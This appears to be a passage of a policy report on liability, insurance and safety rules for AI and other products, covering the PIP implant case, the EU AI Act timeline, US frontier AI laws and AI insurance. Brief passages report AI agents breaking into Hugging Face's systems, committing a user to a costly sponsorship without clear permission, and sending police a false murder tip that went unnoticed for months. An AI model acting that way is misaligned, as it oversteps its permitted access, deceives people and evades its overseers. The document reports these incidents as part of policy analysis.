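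Refusing to insure a company is one of the strongest tools an insurer has, and the French system took it away. AGF could still limit its coverage, and it proposed a policy that paid only for harm in France and its overseas territories. The pricing office accepted that clause. About 30,000 of PIP's estimated 400,000 victims were in France, so the policy excluded more than nine in ten of them.

A German woman who had received PIP implants in 2006 sued her doctor, TÜV and PIP's insurer, Allianz. French law let victims claim directly from the insurer. She argued that the clause in Allianz's policy indirectly discriminated by nationality, which the EU's founding treaties forbid. The Court of Justice ruled that this ban applies only to situations governed by EU law, which did not require manufacturers to insure themselves. The EU's free-movement rules did not bring the case under EU law either,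 because she had not travelled to another country for her operation, PIP and Allianz were both French, and the clause had not hindered the sale of implants abroad.

The court therefore never decided whether the clause was fair. It contrasted the case with car insurance, where a 2009 directive requires each member state to ensure that a driver's policy also covers accidents in the other member states. EU law let French implants be sold across Europe without requiring their insurance to cover injuries outside France.

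### Sufficient cover, with no sum

Article 10(16) of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to have measures in place "to provide sufficient financial coverage" for their potential liability. The coverage must be proportionate to the device's risk class, its type and the size of the company. The article does not specify an amount, mention insurance or state where the coverage must apply. In the recitals, the European Union justified the requirement on the grounds that injured people can claim compensation. The insurer Chubb quoted the article in a 2021 note to medical device companies and commented first on what the Regulation leaves unspecified.

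Legislators had a reason to avoid a fixed sum, since an amount that suits a maker of heart valves would ruin a small firm that makes bandages. But the risk class already accounts for that difference, and adding company size lowers the requirement for the firms least able to pay from their own assets. A small firm can still put many people at risk, as PIP did when its implants reached hundreds of thousands of women.

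In the worked example, the dangerous maker with only 5 million euros in assets chooses level C only if its cover and assets together exceed 25 million. If an official decides that 5 million of cover is proportionate for a firm of that size, the maker stays at B. It now pays a premium, and its victims recover somewhat more, but the product is no safer.

The same article may also help liability insurers by making claims easier, which should eventually give them better data. If an authority believes a device has injured someone, it must, on request, help the patient or the patient's health insurer obtain the maker's documents, within the limits of data protection and trade secrets.

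### What cyber insurers had to work with

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data leaks since the late 1990s, but for most of that time they had few successful lawsuits to learn from. People whose data had leaked struggled to prove a loss in American courts, as they did in European ones. From 2003 California required companies to notify people whose data had leaked, and by 2018 every state did. This safety rule gave insurers some of the missing information, a rough public count of leaks. Companies also paid for the notices, and for the lawyers and credit monitoring that came with them, so they had a loss to insure even if nobody sued.

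Cyber insurance prices remained crude. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and colleagues, 2019) examined the policies and price formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others adjusted it for the customer's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas used information about the customer's security, so under the others a company that improved its security paid the same as before.

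Losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose steeply from about 2019. In response, insurers raised prices, cut coverage limits and began to require customers to use a second proof of identity at login. This is the best example in the field of claims leading to safety conditions. However, most of the claims were for companies' own losses and did not depend on a victim winning a lawsuit, so the example is weaker evidence about liability than it first appears.

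Trout notes that in the 2010s traditional property insurers found they were covering cyber losses under policies that never mentioned them, a problem the industry called "silent cyber". The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They refused to pay, citing exclusions for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeal court sided with Merck in 2023. That year Lloyd's of London began requiring its cyber insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

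Lawsuits can also reduce what insurers learn. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to hacks. They found that lawyers often restrict what forensic investigators may tell the client's insurer, and often ask them not to recommend improvements, for fear that plaintiffs will obtain the documents. An insurer may then pay for a hack without learning how it happened.

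### The AI insurance market

Insurers now use the term "silent AI" for policies that might cover AI losses without mentioning AI. According to Trout, very few policies mentioned AI in late 2025. If an AI system in a physical product injured someone, the developer's general liability policy might pay. If an AI agent wrote faulty code or gave a client wrong information, a policy for professional mistakes might pay. Courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour, and brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far.

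Insurers have started to exclude or limit cover for losses involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but with a very low limit. In 2025 a broker described to the Financial Times a policy that pays up to $5 million for most losses but only $25,000 for those involving AI.

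A few companies sell policies written for AI, and they have had to find substitutes for claims data. The Canadian firm Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for claims if a customer's model performs markedly worse than it did when Armilla tested it. A chatbot that falls from 95 percent correct answers to 85 percent might qualify. Testing makes the risk measurable, but a chatbot that was 85 percent correct from the start would not trigger a payment, even though its mistakes do just as much harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has written its own safety standard for AI agents and bases its cover on audits against that standard. There have been too few losses so far to know whether firms that pass such an audit cause fewer of them.

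It is also unclear whose policy should pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship worth 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying almost 4,000 euros to attend. The agent had permission to contact people but probably not to commit that much money. If the user is responsible, he bears the loss himself, but if the developer is, the loss falls on the developer's insurer. Yao thinks courts can decide who is responsible by checking the interaction log for where the agent departed from its instructions. Until courts have decided enough cases, an insurer has to guess how often agents go wrong and how much of the loss its customer will bear.

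The largest developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower.

Disasters are mostly uninsured. Trout expects practically every existing policy to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for a single mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim leaks the data of 100,000 people and faces 50 lawsuits, its insurer pays $5 million in total. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An insurer could refuse to pay for much of the damage under the infrastructure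 exclusion.

### When insurance would make AI developers safer

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. An insurer can improve on a company's own decisions only if something already distorts them, so the first step is to look for distortions. Customers already punish a developer whose chatbot invents facts, so Trout sees little for an insurer to add there, but a stronger case for insurance against rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

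In frontier AI, Trout finds several distortions of this kind. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can use the results. Companies are racing for market share, and work to prevent a disaster that may never happen wins them few customers. An accident at one company would also damage the reputation of all the others, and no company takes that fully into account. An insurer that covers several developers would gain from research that made all of them safer. American car insurers have funded such work for decades through an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

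As evidence that safety is neglected, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question also included everyday problems, such as biased decisions, among its examples, about as many people wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that disasters are the neglected part of safety. But the survey measures opinion, and a change of wording is weak evidence for that conclusion.

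Trout had expected the main distortion to be that developers could not pay for a disaster. The test was whether they could pay $20 billion themselves, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. OpenAI has grown a great deal since, to annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). At that rate, $20 billion is about half a year of losses. Investors have funded losses of that size in the hope of growth, but they may be less willing to fund payments to victims.

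Trout concluded that AI developers' inability to pay for accidents matters less than the race between them. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If that is right, a premium would not change their behaviour much either, since it would be far smaller than the reserve. Insurance would then have to change behaviour through its conditions, with the insurer demanding certain precautions and the developer accepting them because it could not operate without cover. That requires a law making cover compulsory, which Trout recommends, and an insurer that knows which precautions to demand.

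### What the sceptics say

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout summarises their examples of insurers that did not control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), drawing on cybersecurity, where insurers had many more incidents to learn from than AI insurers have today.

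To address price competition, Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would cover a few major developers for the disasters that ordinary policies exclude. With no rivals, it could refuse a careless developer without losing the business to a laxer insurer. The companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, but each would also pay for the others' accidents. Trout's employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

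Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is less optimistic about private insurance for the largest harms. Insurers do well where they can identify the victims and count the loss, as with a chatbot's mistakes. States have often had to cover nuclear accidents as a last resort, and AI harms that spread across borders may exceed what any one state can handle. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should back a private technology that does not clearly benefit the public the way vaccination does.

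The experience of ransomware insurance supports the sceptics on disasters. Insurers imposed useful conditions after they had paid thousands of claims, and rare catastrophes don't produce that many. Near misses could supply some of the missing data. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's AI agents tried to complete visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. He adds that the company found out only months later from its logs. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all such incidents they knew of. If insurers could see those reports, they could compare developers without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

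### Compulsory cover, caps and state backstops

Companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure, so the usual answer is to make cover compulsory, which makes them pay the expected damages in advance through their premiums. Judson Boomhower studied such a requirement for Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The requirement immediately drove about 5 percent of producers out of business, mostly small ones that tended to have poor environmental records, and groundwater contamination fell sharply. The law can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. According to Trout, theory slightly favours asset requirements where a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and compulsory insurance where it mainly controls how bad the accident gets.

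Trout warns against a law that requires every AI firm to insure for small amounts, and prefers to require high limits for disasters at a few developers. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself, because the company would be judging its own safety and paying its own claims.

Compulsory insurance achieves little if it begins before victims have a usable claim, because the policy never pays, competition pushes the premium towards zero, and the insurer has no reason to inspect anything. The law also has to settle what happens to a company that no insurer will cover. If the company must stop selling, insurers decide who may stay in business, with almost no data to justify their decisions. If the state finds it an insurer, as France did for the breast implant maker PIP, the other insurers' refusal does not protect the public.

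A liability cap limits the total a company can owe. It makes the risk easier to insure, because the insurer knows the worst case, but it also removes the incentive to prevent harm above the cap. In the worked example, a cap of 20 million euros makes even a rich maker go back from level C to level B, because the extra care would then cost 0.25 million euros and save only 0.2 million.

A state backstop pays the losses above what private insurers will cover. Victims recover more, but if the backstop is free, the developer gets a subsidy that grows with the danger of its product. Trout has proposed that the state charge developers a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety. That premium would be hard to set, because the state would have no more claims to base it on than a private insurer does.

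In 1957 American insurers had almost no nuclear reactor claims on which to base a price. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available, which was $60 million. It added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. The private insurers joined together to offer their share, and they sent engineers to inspect the plants, which partly made up for the missing claims. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool funded by reactor operators. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

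The pool spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, most of which are variations on a few well-understood designs. If six AI developers shared a $20 billion loss in the same way, each would owe more than $3 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt.

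## Artificial intelligence: different orders in Europe and the United States

Insurers can price AI accidents only after victims have started to win claims, and the claims a victim can bring depend heavily on where she lives. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until after strict liability for software begins, and three American states have passed safety rules for frontier AI developers. As a result, the common summary that Europe regulates AI first and leaves liability for later, while the United States relies on lawsuits, has been about half wrong since July 2026.

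### The liability directive that Europe withdrew

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 was milder, because victims would still have had to prove fault under national law. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the proposal, describes the proposal's two main tools, a presumption about causation and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

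Suppose an employer rejects a woman because CV-sorting software, which its developer trained mostly on the records of male employees, ranked her last. To claim damages from the developer under fault-based law, she has to prove that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her low ranking, and that the ranking cost her the job. The second point is usually the hardest to prove, because the ranking happens inside software she has never seen. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent such harm and that the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the ranking. The court would then have presumed that the breach did affect it, unless the developer proved otherwise. National law would still have decided whether a lost chance of a job counted as damage.

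For developers of high-risk systems, the directive relied mainly on duties in the AI Act, so legislators suspended work on the directive until they had agreed on the Act. If the directive had survived, the later postponement of those duties would have left the woman with no breach to prove until the end of 2027.

A study for Parliament in September 2024 recommended a broader law that also covered general-purpose AI and ordinary software. In February 2025 the Commission instead announced that it would withdraw the proposal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the stated reason was a lack of agreement. Soares reported that Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated this reason to Parliament in October 2026, saying that national governments had been very reluctant. But Poland, which chaired the governments' meetings in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue.

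Parliament was divided too. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the centre-right, liberal and nationalist groups on that committee sided with the Commission. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the directive, broke with his group and warned of a "Wild West". The withdrawal became official in October 2025. That December the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

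### When the AI Act's rules apply

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts detailed requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document their models, and developers of the most capable ones must also test for and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

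| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
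| 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for software, including AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk safety components of regulated products |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities and conformity assessment. Late standards are a reasonable ground for some delay, since without them developers have only general requirements to build to. The amendment added the ban that starts in December 2026, but it did not delay the earlier bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points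 out.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, even inside a regulated product. Anyone injured by such a feature will have no high-risk duty to cite.

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces much of the Act, gained new powers over the AI systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep data and documents. That could indirectly help a victim who sues, because a court can require the company to disclose only what still exists. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. It must publish its decisions, so a finding of non-compliance would be easy to cite in court. But it can close a case without finding a breach if it accepts commitments from the company.

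The fines go into the EU budget, which bears out Brando Benifei's point that they punish companies without compensating victims.

### Strict liability before the high-risk rules

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, strict product liability will come almost a year before the safety rules. For safety components the gap is nearly twenty months, although the products that contain them often have older safety rules. For general-purpose models the safety rules came first, by sixteen months. That is short compared with the twelve years between Europe's first safety rules for electrical goods and its product liability directive.

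Both laws mostly exempt products already on sale, but with different cutoff dates. The AI Act's duties apply to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after those duties take effect, or if public authorities are meant to use it, in which case the compliance deadline is August 2030.

| First supplied in the EU | Strict liability for the developer of separately sold software | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
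|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | Uncertain | Only after a significant change in design |
| 9 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 | Yes | Only after a significant change in design |
| From 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |

The table covers systems that are high-risk because of their use. A CV-sorting program that reaches customers in November 2026 and never changes much could permanently escape both laws. If it launches in November 2027, its developer faces liability but not the duties. Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. American device makers held back improved designs during lawsuits for a similar reason.

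The effect is probably smaller for AI, because developers update their systems often and soon lose customers if they don't. The AI Act's test is whether a system has undergone "significant changes", while the liability directive treats a product as new if someone has substantially modified it. An update might therefore meet one test but not the other.

Whether strict liability starts on time depends on national parliaments. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third of member states had published draft laws as of June. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* records that Germany's upper house commented on the government's bill in January. The lower house did not pass the bill until 8 October.

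Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had already adopted theirs, so at least four of the 27 states will be on time, compared with three of twelve in 1988. Others may have finished during the autumn.

Austria is one of the late states. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, according to Januschewsky, and took comments until 12 November. The draft would cover products supplied after 8 December. A state that passes its law next spring will have to decide whether to apply it to products already sold. If it does not, people injured by those products may be able to sue the state for the delay, under a principle the Court of Justice established in 1991.

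### Harms the new liability law leaves out

The new directive, which applies from 9 December, will not help the woman whom the CV sorter ranked last. It covers injury and damage to private property or private data, and she has suffered none of these. From December 2027 the AI Act will require developers of such software to check their training data for bias. An authority can fine a developer that fails to do so, but the woman will still have to rely on national law for compensation. EU equality law eases the burden of proof for job applicants, though generally only in claims against the employer, not the developer.

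Pure financial loss is in the same position. A credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses a loan can make someone lose a house without damaging anything she owns. Most harm to companies also falls outside the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. The withdrawn proposal would have helped companies too, since it applied to any fault-based claim that national law recognised.

The new directive also does not address harm that an AI system does before anyone has supplied it or started to use it. That limit attracted little attention until the summer of 2026, when AI systems under test began to cause incidents outside the companies testing them.

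### American safety rules for frontier developers

California passed SB 53, the first American state law of this kind, in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes its main duties in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A company with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. It must report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

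New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

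These laws offer victims little. In California, only the state attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger, but the law gives injured people no new claim. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, stated that it created no private right to sue. The Act's fine for a first violation is also at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers.

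In the same year, California's legislature chose differently for another kind of AI. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets an injured person sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The frontier laws may still help some victims. A lawyer can compare what a company promised in its published safety framework with what it did, and can use an incident report to show that the company knew of a problem by a certain date. However, a breach helps a claimant most when the rule was meant to prevent her kind of harm, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A family suing over one death would struggle to show that the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

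The Illinois audits raise the question French courts faced with the certifier TÜV Rheinland, whether an auditor is liable to victims for a danger it missed. If the developer cannot pay, victims will seek compensation from the auditor.

The federal government has pressured state AI rules but not state liability law. An executive order of December 2025 told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order does not address liability for harm that AI products cause.

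### What existing American law offers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts doubt this. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether a model's developer or the business using it should be held responsible for what it does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

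Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is somewhat more optimistic about the older law. Ohm told a Senate hearing and the reporter covering it that state negligence and product liability law might apply, as might laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, but expects years of confusing judgments first. Ohm also urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

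American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas or expressions in its replies. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the distinction. The new European directive defines software as a product, but it is similarly unclear whether its liability rules cover a chatbot's wrong answers.

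The White House is relying on company commitments as well as lawsuits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies on 9 October to report incidents and repair any harm. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary and give victims no legal claim, but a company that publicly makes one and breaks it might still be sued for deceiving the public.

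### The main lawsuits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents accessed without permission the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging a breach of the state's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the incident was serious.

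LASST wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It does not ask for damages, so an order would work much like a safety rule for one company and compensate nobody. The case could show how a court applies a computer-access law to an act that perhaps no employee chose. But it might end without an answer if the judge decides that a group whose own systems were untouched has no right to bring the claim.

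The larger cases concern people who talk to chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on policies for all developers. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

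Suits by states avoid part of the problem that defeated Richard Lloyd's case against Google in Britain. A state can ask a court to penalise a misleading claim about safety without proving what each user lost. But penalties usually go to the state, and families who want compensation for a death generally still have to prove that the chatbot caused it.

For now, American safety rules and lawsuits barely overlap, because the state rules deal mainly with catastrophes and the lawsuits that seek money deal mainly with harm to individual users. Meeting every duty in SB 53 does little to protect a developer from the attorneys general, and a developer with an excellent record on teenage users may still be careless about biological weapons.

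### Bills in Congress

The incident at Hugging Face gave supporters of liability an example that did not depend on vulnerable users. Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing on 30 September, summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on AI agents. The bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

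Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the CLAIM Act, in early October. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and deleted patient records, even though its developer had installed every limit that specialists recommended, the developer would probably owe nothing under the Hawley–Murphy approach but would have to pay under Trahan's draft. If the developer had skipped the limits, it could be liable under either, but under Hawley–Murphy the hospital would have to show which limits were missing and why they were reasonable. That is difficult when safeguards change every few months. Developers also can't be sure what a court will require, and in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, such uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care.

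An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, says that private parties and the federal and state attorneys general could sue over defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds.

Some members of Congress drew the opposite lesson from the summer's incidents and asked for rules. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* justifies keeping the records on the grounds that official investigators need them. The records would also be the best evidence for someone who later sued, if the law gave that person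 access to them.

The usual objection to both kinds of bill is competition with China. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposing parties, both raised it at the hearing. Democrat Ruben Gallego replied that China, which censors the internet so heavily, was unlikely to let AI agents operate freely. The objection is stronger against rules that delay a launch than against liability, which costs a developer little unless its system causes harm or looks likely to. None of these bills has become law.

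### The split in the European Parliament

In Europe the incident revived a liability proposal that the Commission had withdrawn a year earlier. The Commission was already examining AI agents that had reached outside organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 October the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability in a debate on global AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who compared AI to an exploding phone charger, wanted a new liability act that also covers testing and development, Stanciuc reported.

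The charger is a weak analogy for the Hugging Face incident. From 9 December, someone injured by faulty software will have much the same claim as someone injured by a faulty charger, at least in states that have adopted the new law. But Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI had not sold it the agents that broke in. The law on testing and development that Van Sparrentak demands would address that gap, which neither the new directive nor the rules for charger makers cover. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary national or state law.

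Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the work on the July amendment, accused Socialists and Greens of living on "a completely different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She claimed that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the amendment postponed the Act's longest chapter. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took the same position as Kokalari on autonomous agents. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most here, do apply, so the dispute is about whether the Commission enforces them and who pays if they fail.

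In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Uuk said that about three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent developers formal requests for information. The news service MLex reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients. Voss thinks this is too little, and complains that companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models.

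Voss's position also kept the debate from splitting neatly between left and right. According to Soares, Voss used the debate to propose an international inspection regime for AI modelled on nuclear energy's, with mandatory testing before sale, incident reports and liability. He has argued for AI liability since 2020, even though his own political group helped to end one proposal for it.

Síkela answered that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some aspects of the problem. They cover an injured consumer better than a company that an AI agent hacks or a job applicant whom software treats unfairly. The Commission has not promised a new proposal.

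### How developers have responded

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc, although he declined an invitation to the Senate hearing.

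One explanation is that OpenAI now wants the rules because it already bears the cost. It said that stricter security had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. OpenAI would gain if its competitors had to spend the same. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, made a similar point about smaller competitors that may lack the money. SB 53 limits this effect because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the burden would fall on large and middle-sized rivals, not start-ups.

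Anthropic has also asked for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. All of these measures would apply before harm occurs. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, had already objected in the October debate that nobody can govern a technology "by a blog post", referring to an earlier essay by Amodei.

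Developers have told the public less about how they see liability. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning is useful evidence because a developer that does not know what it would owe cannot easily decide how much to spend on avoiding liability. It does not show that Anthropic has changed anything because of this uncertainty.

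OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use limited what it owed a user to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was higher. A clause like that might reduce the value of many claims by American customers, although courts often refuse to apply such limits to serious injuries. In the EU, the new directive overrides the clause for any harm the directive covers. The clause does not protect OpenAI against claims by people who never accepted the terms, such as the owner of a system that an AI agent breaks into.

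It is hard to say which law, if any, produced these changes. The Commission gained its enforcement powers within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, several American bills and lawsuits followed in the autumn, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to repair its reputation throughout. OpenAI asked for tougher rules before LASST and the eight states sued, so those suits cannot explain the request, although Florida had already sued the company in June. A clearer test may come in 2027, when developers selling high-risk software in Europe will face strict liability for a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect in December. If they start testing and keeping logs before then, liability is the more likely reason, but if they wait, it probably has little effect.

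## Which should come first for frontier AI

Europe will have strict liability for AI software before its high-risk safety rules, largely because it postponed the rules. Among those who have argued about the order for frontier AI, some want safety rules before liability, some want liability first, some would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet the rules, and some would start both together. They disagree mostly about who understands the risks well enough to act on them, and about what to do when a disaster would cost more than any company owns.

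### Rules before lawsuits

Lawsuits deal poorly with harms that are very large or very thinly spread, and frontier AI could cause both. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the damages for the deaths could be more than its developer could ever pay. If a model gave millions of people slightly worse advice, perhaps none of them would be harmed enough to sue. In a 2024 article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave liability a supporting role for frontier AI. Weil, who disagrees with them, writes in a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that they saw liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments bring in meaningful regulation.

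Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote the reply, is about as optimistic about liability as anyone. Yet in *The limits of liability* (2024) he accepts that liability alone does not solve public-good problems, such as paying for safety research that competitors can use for free.

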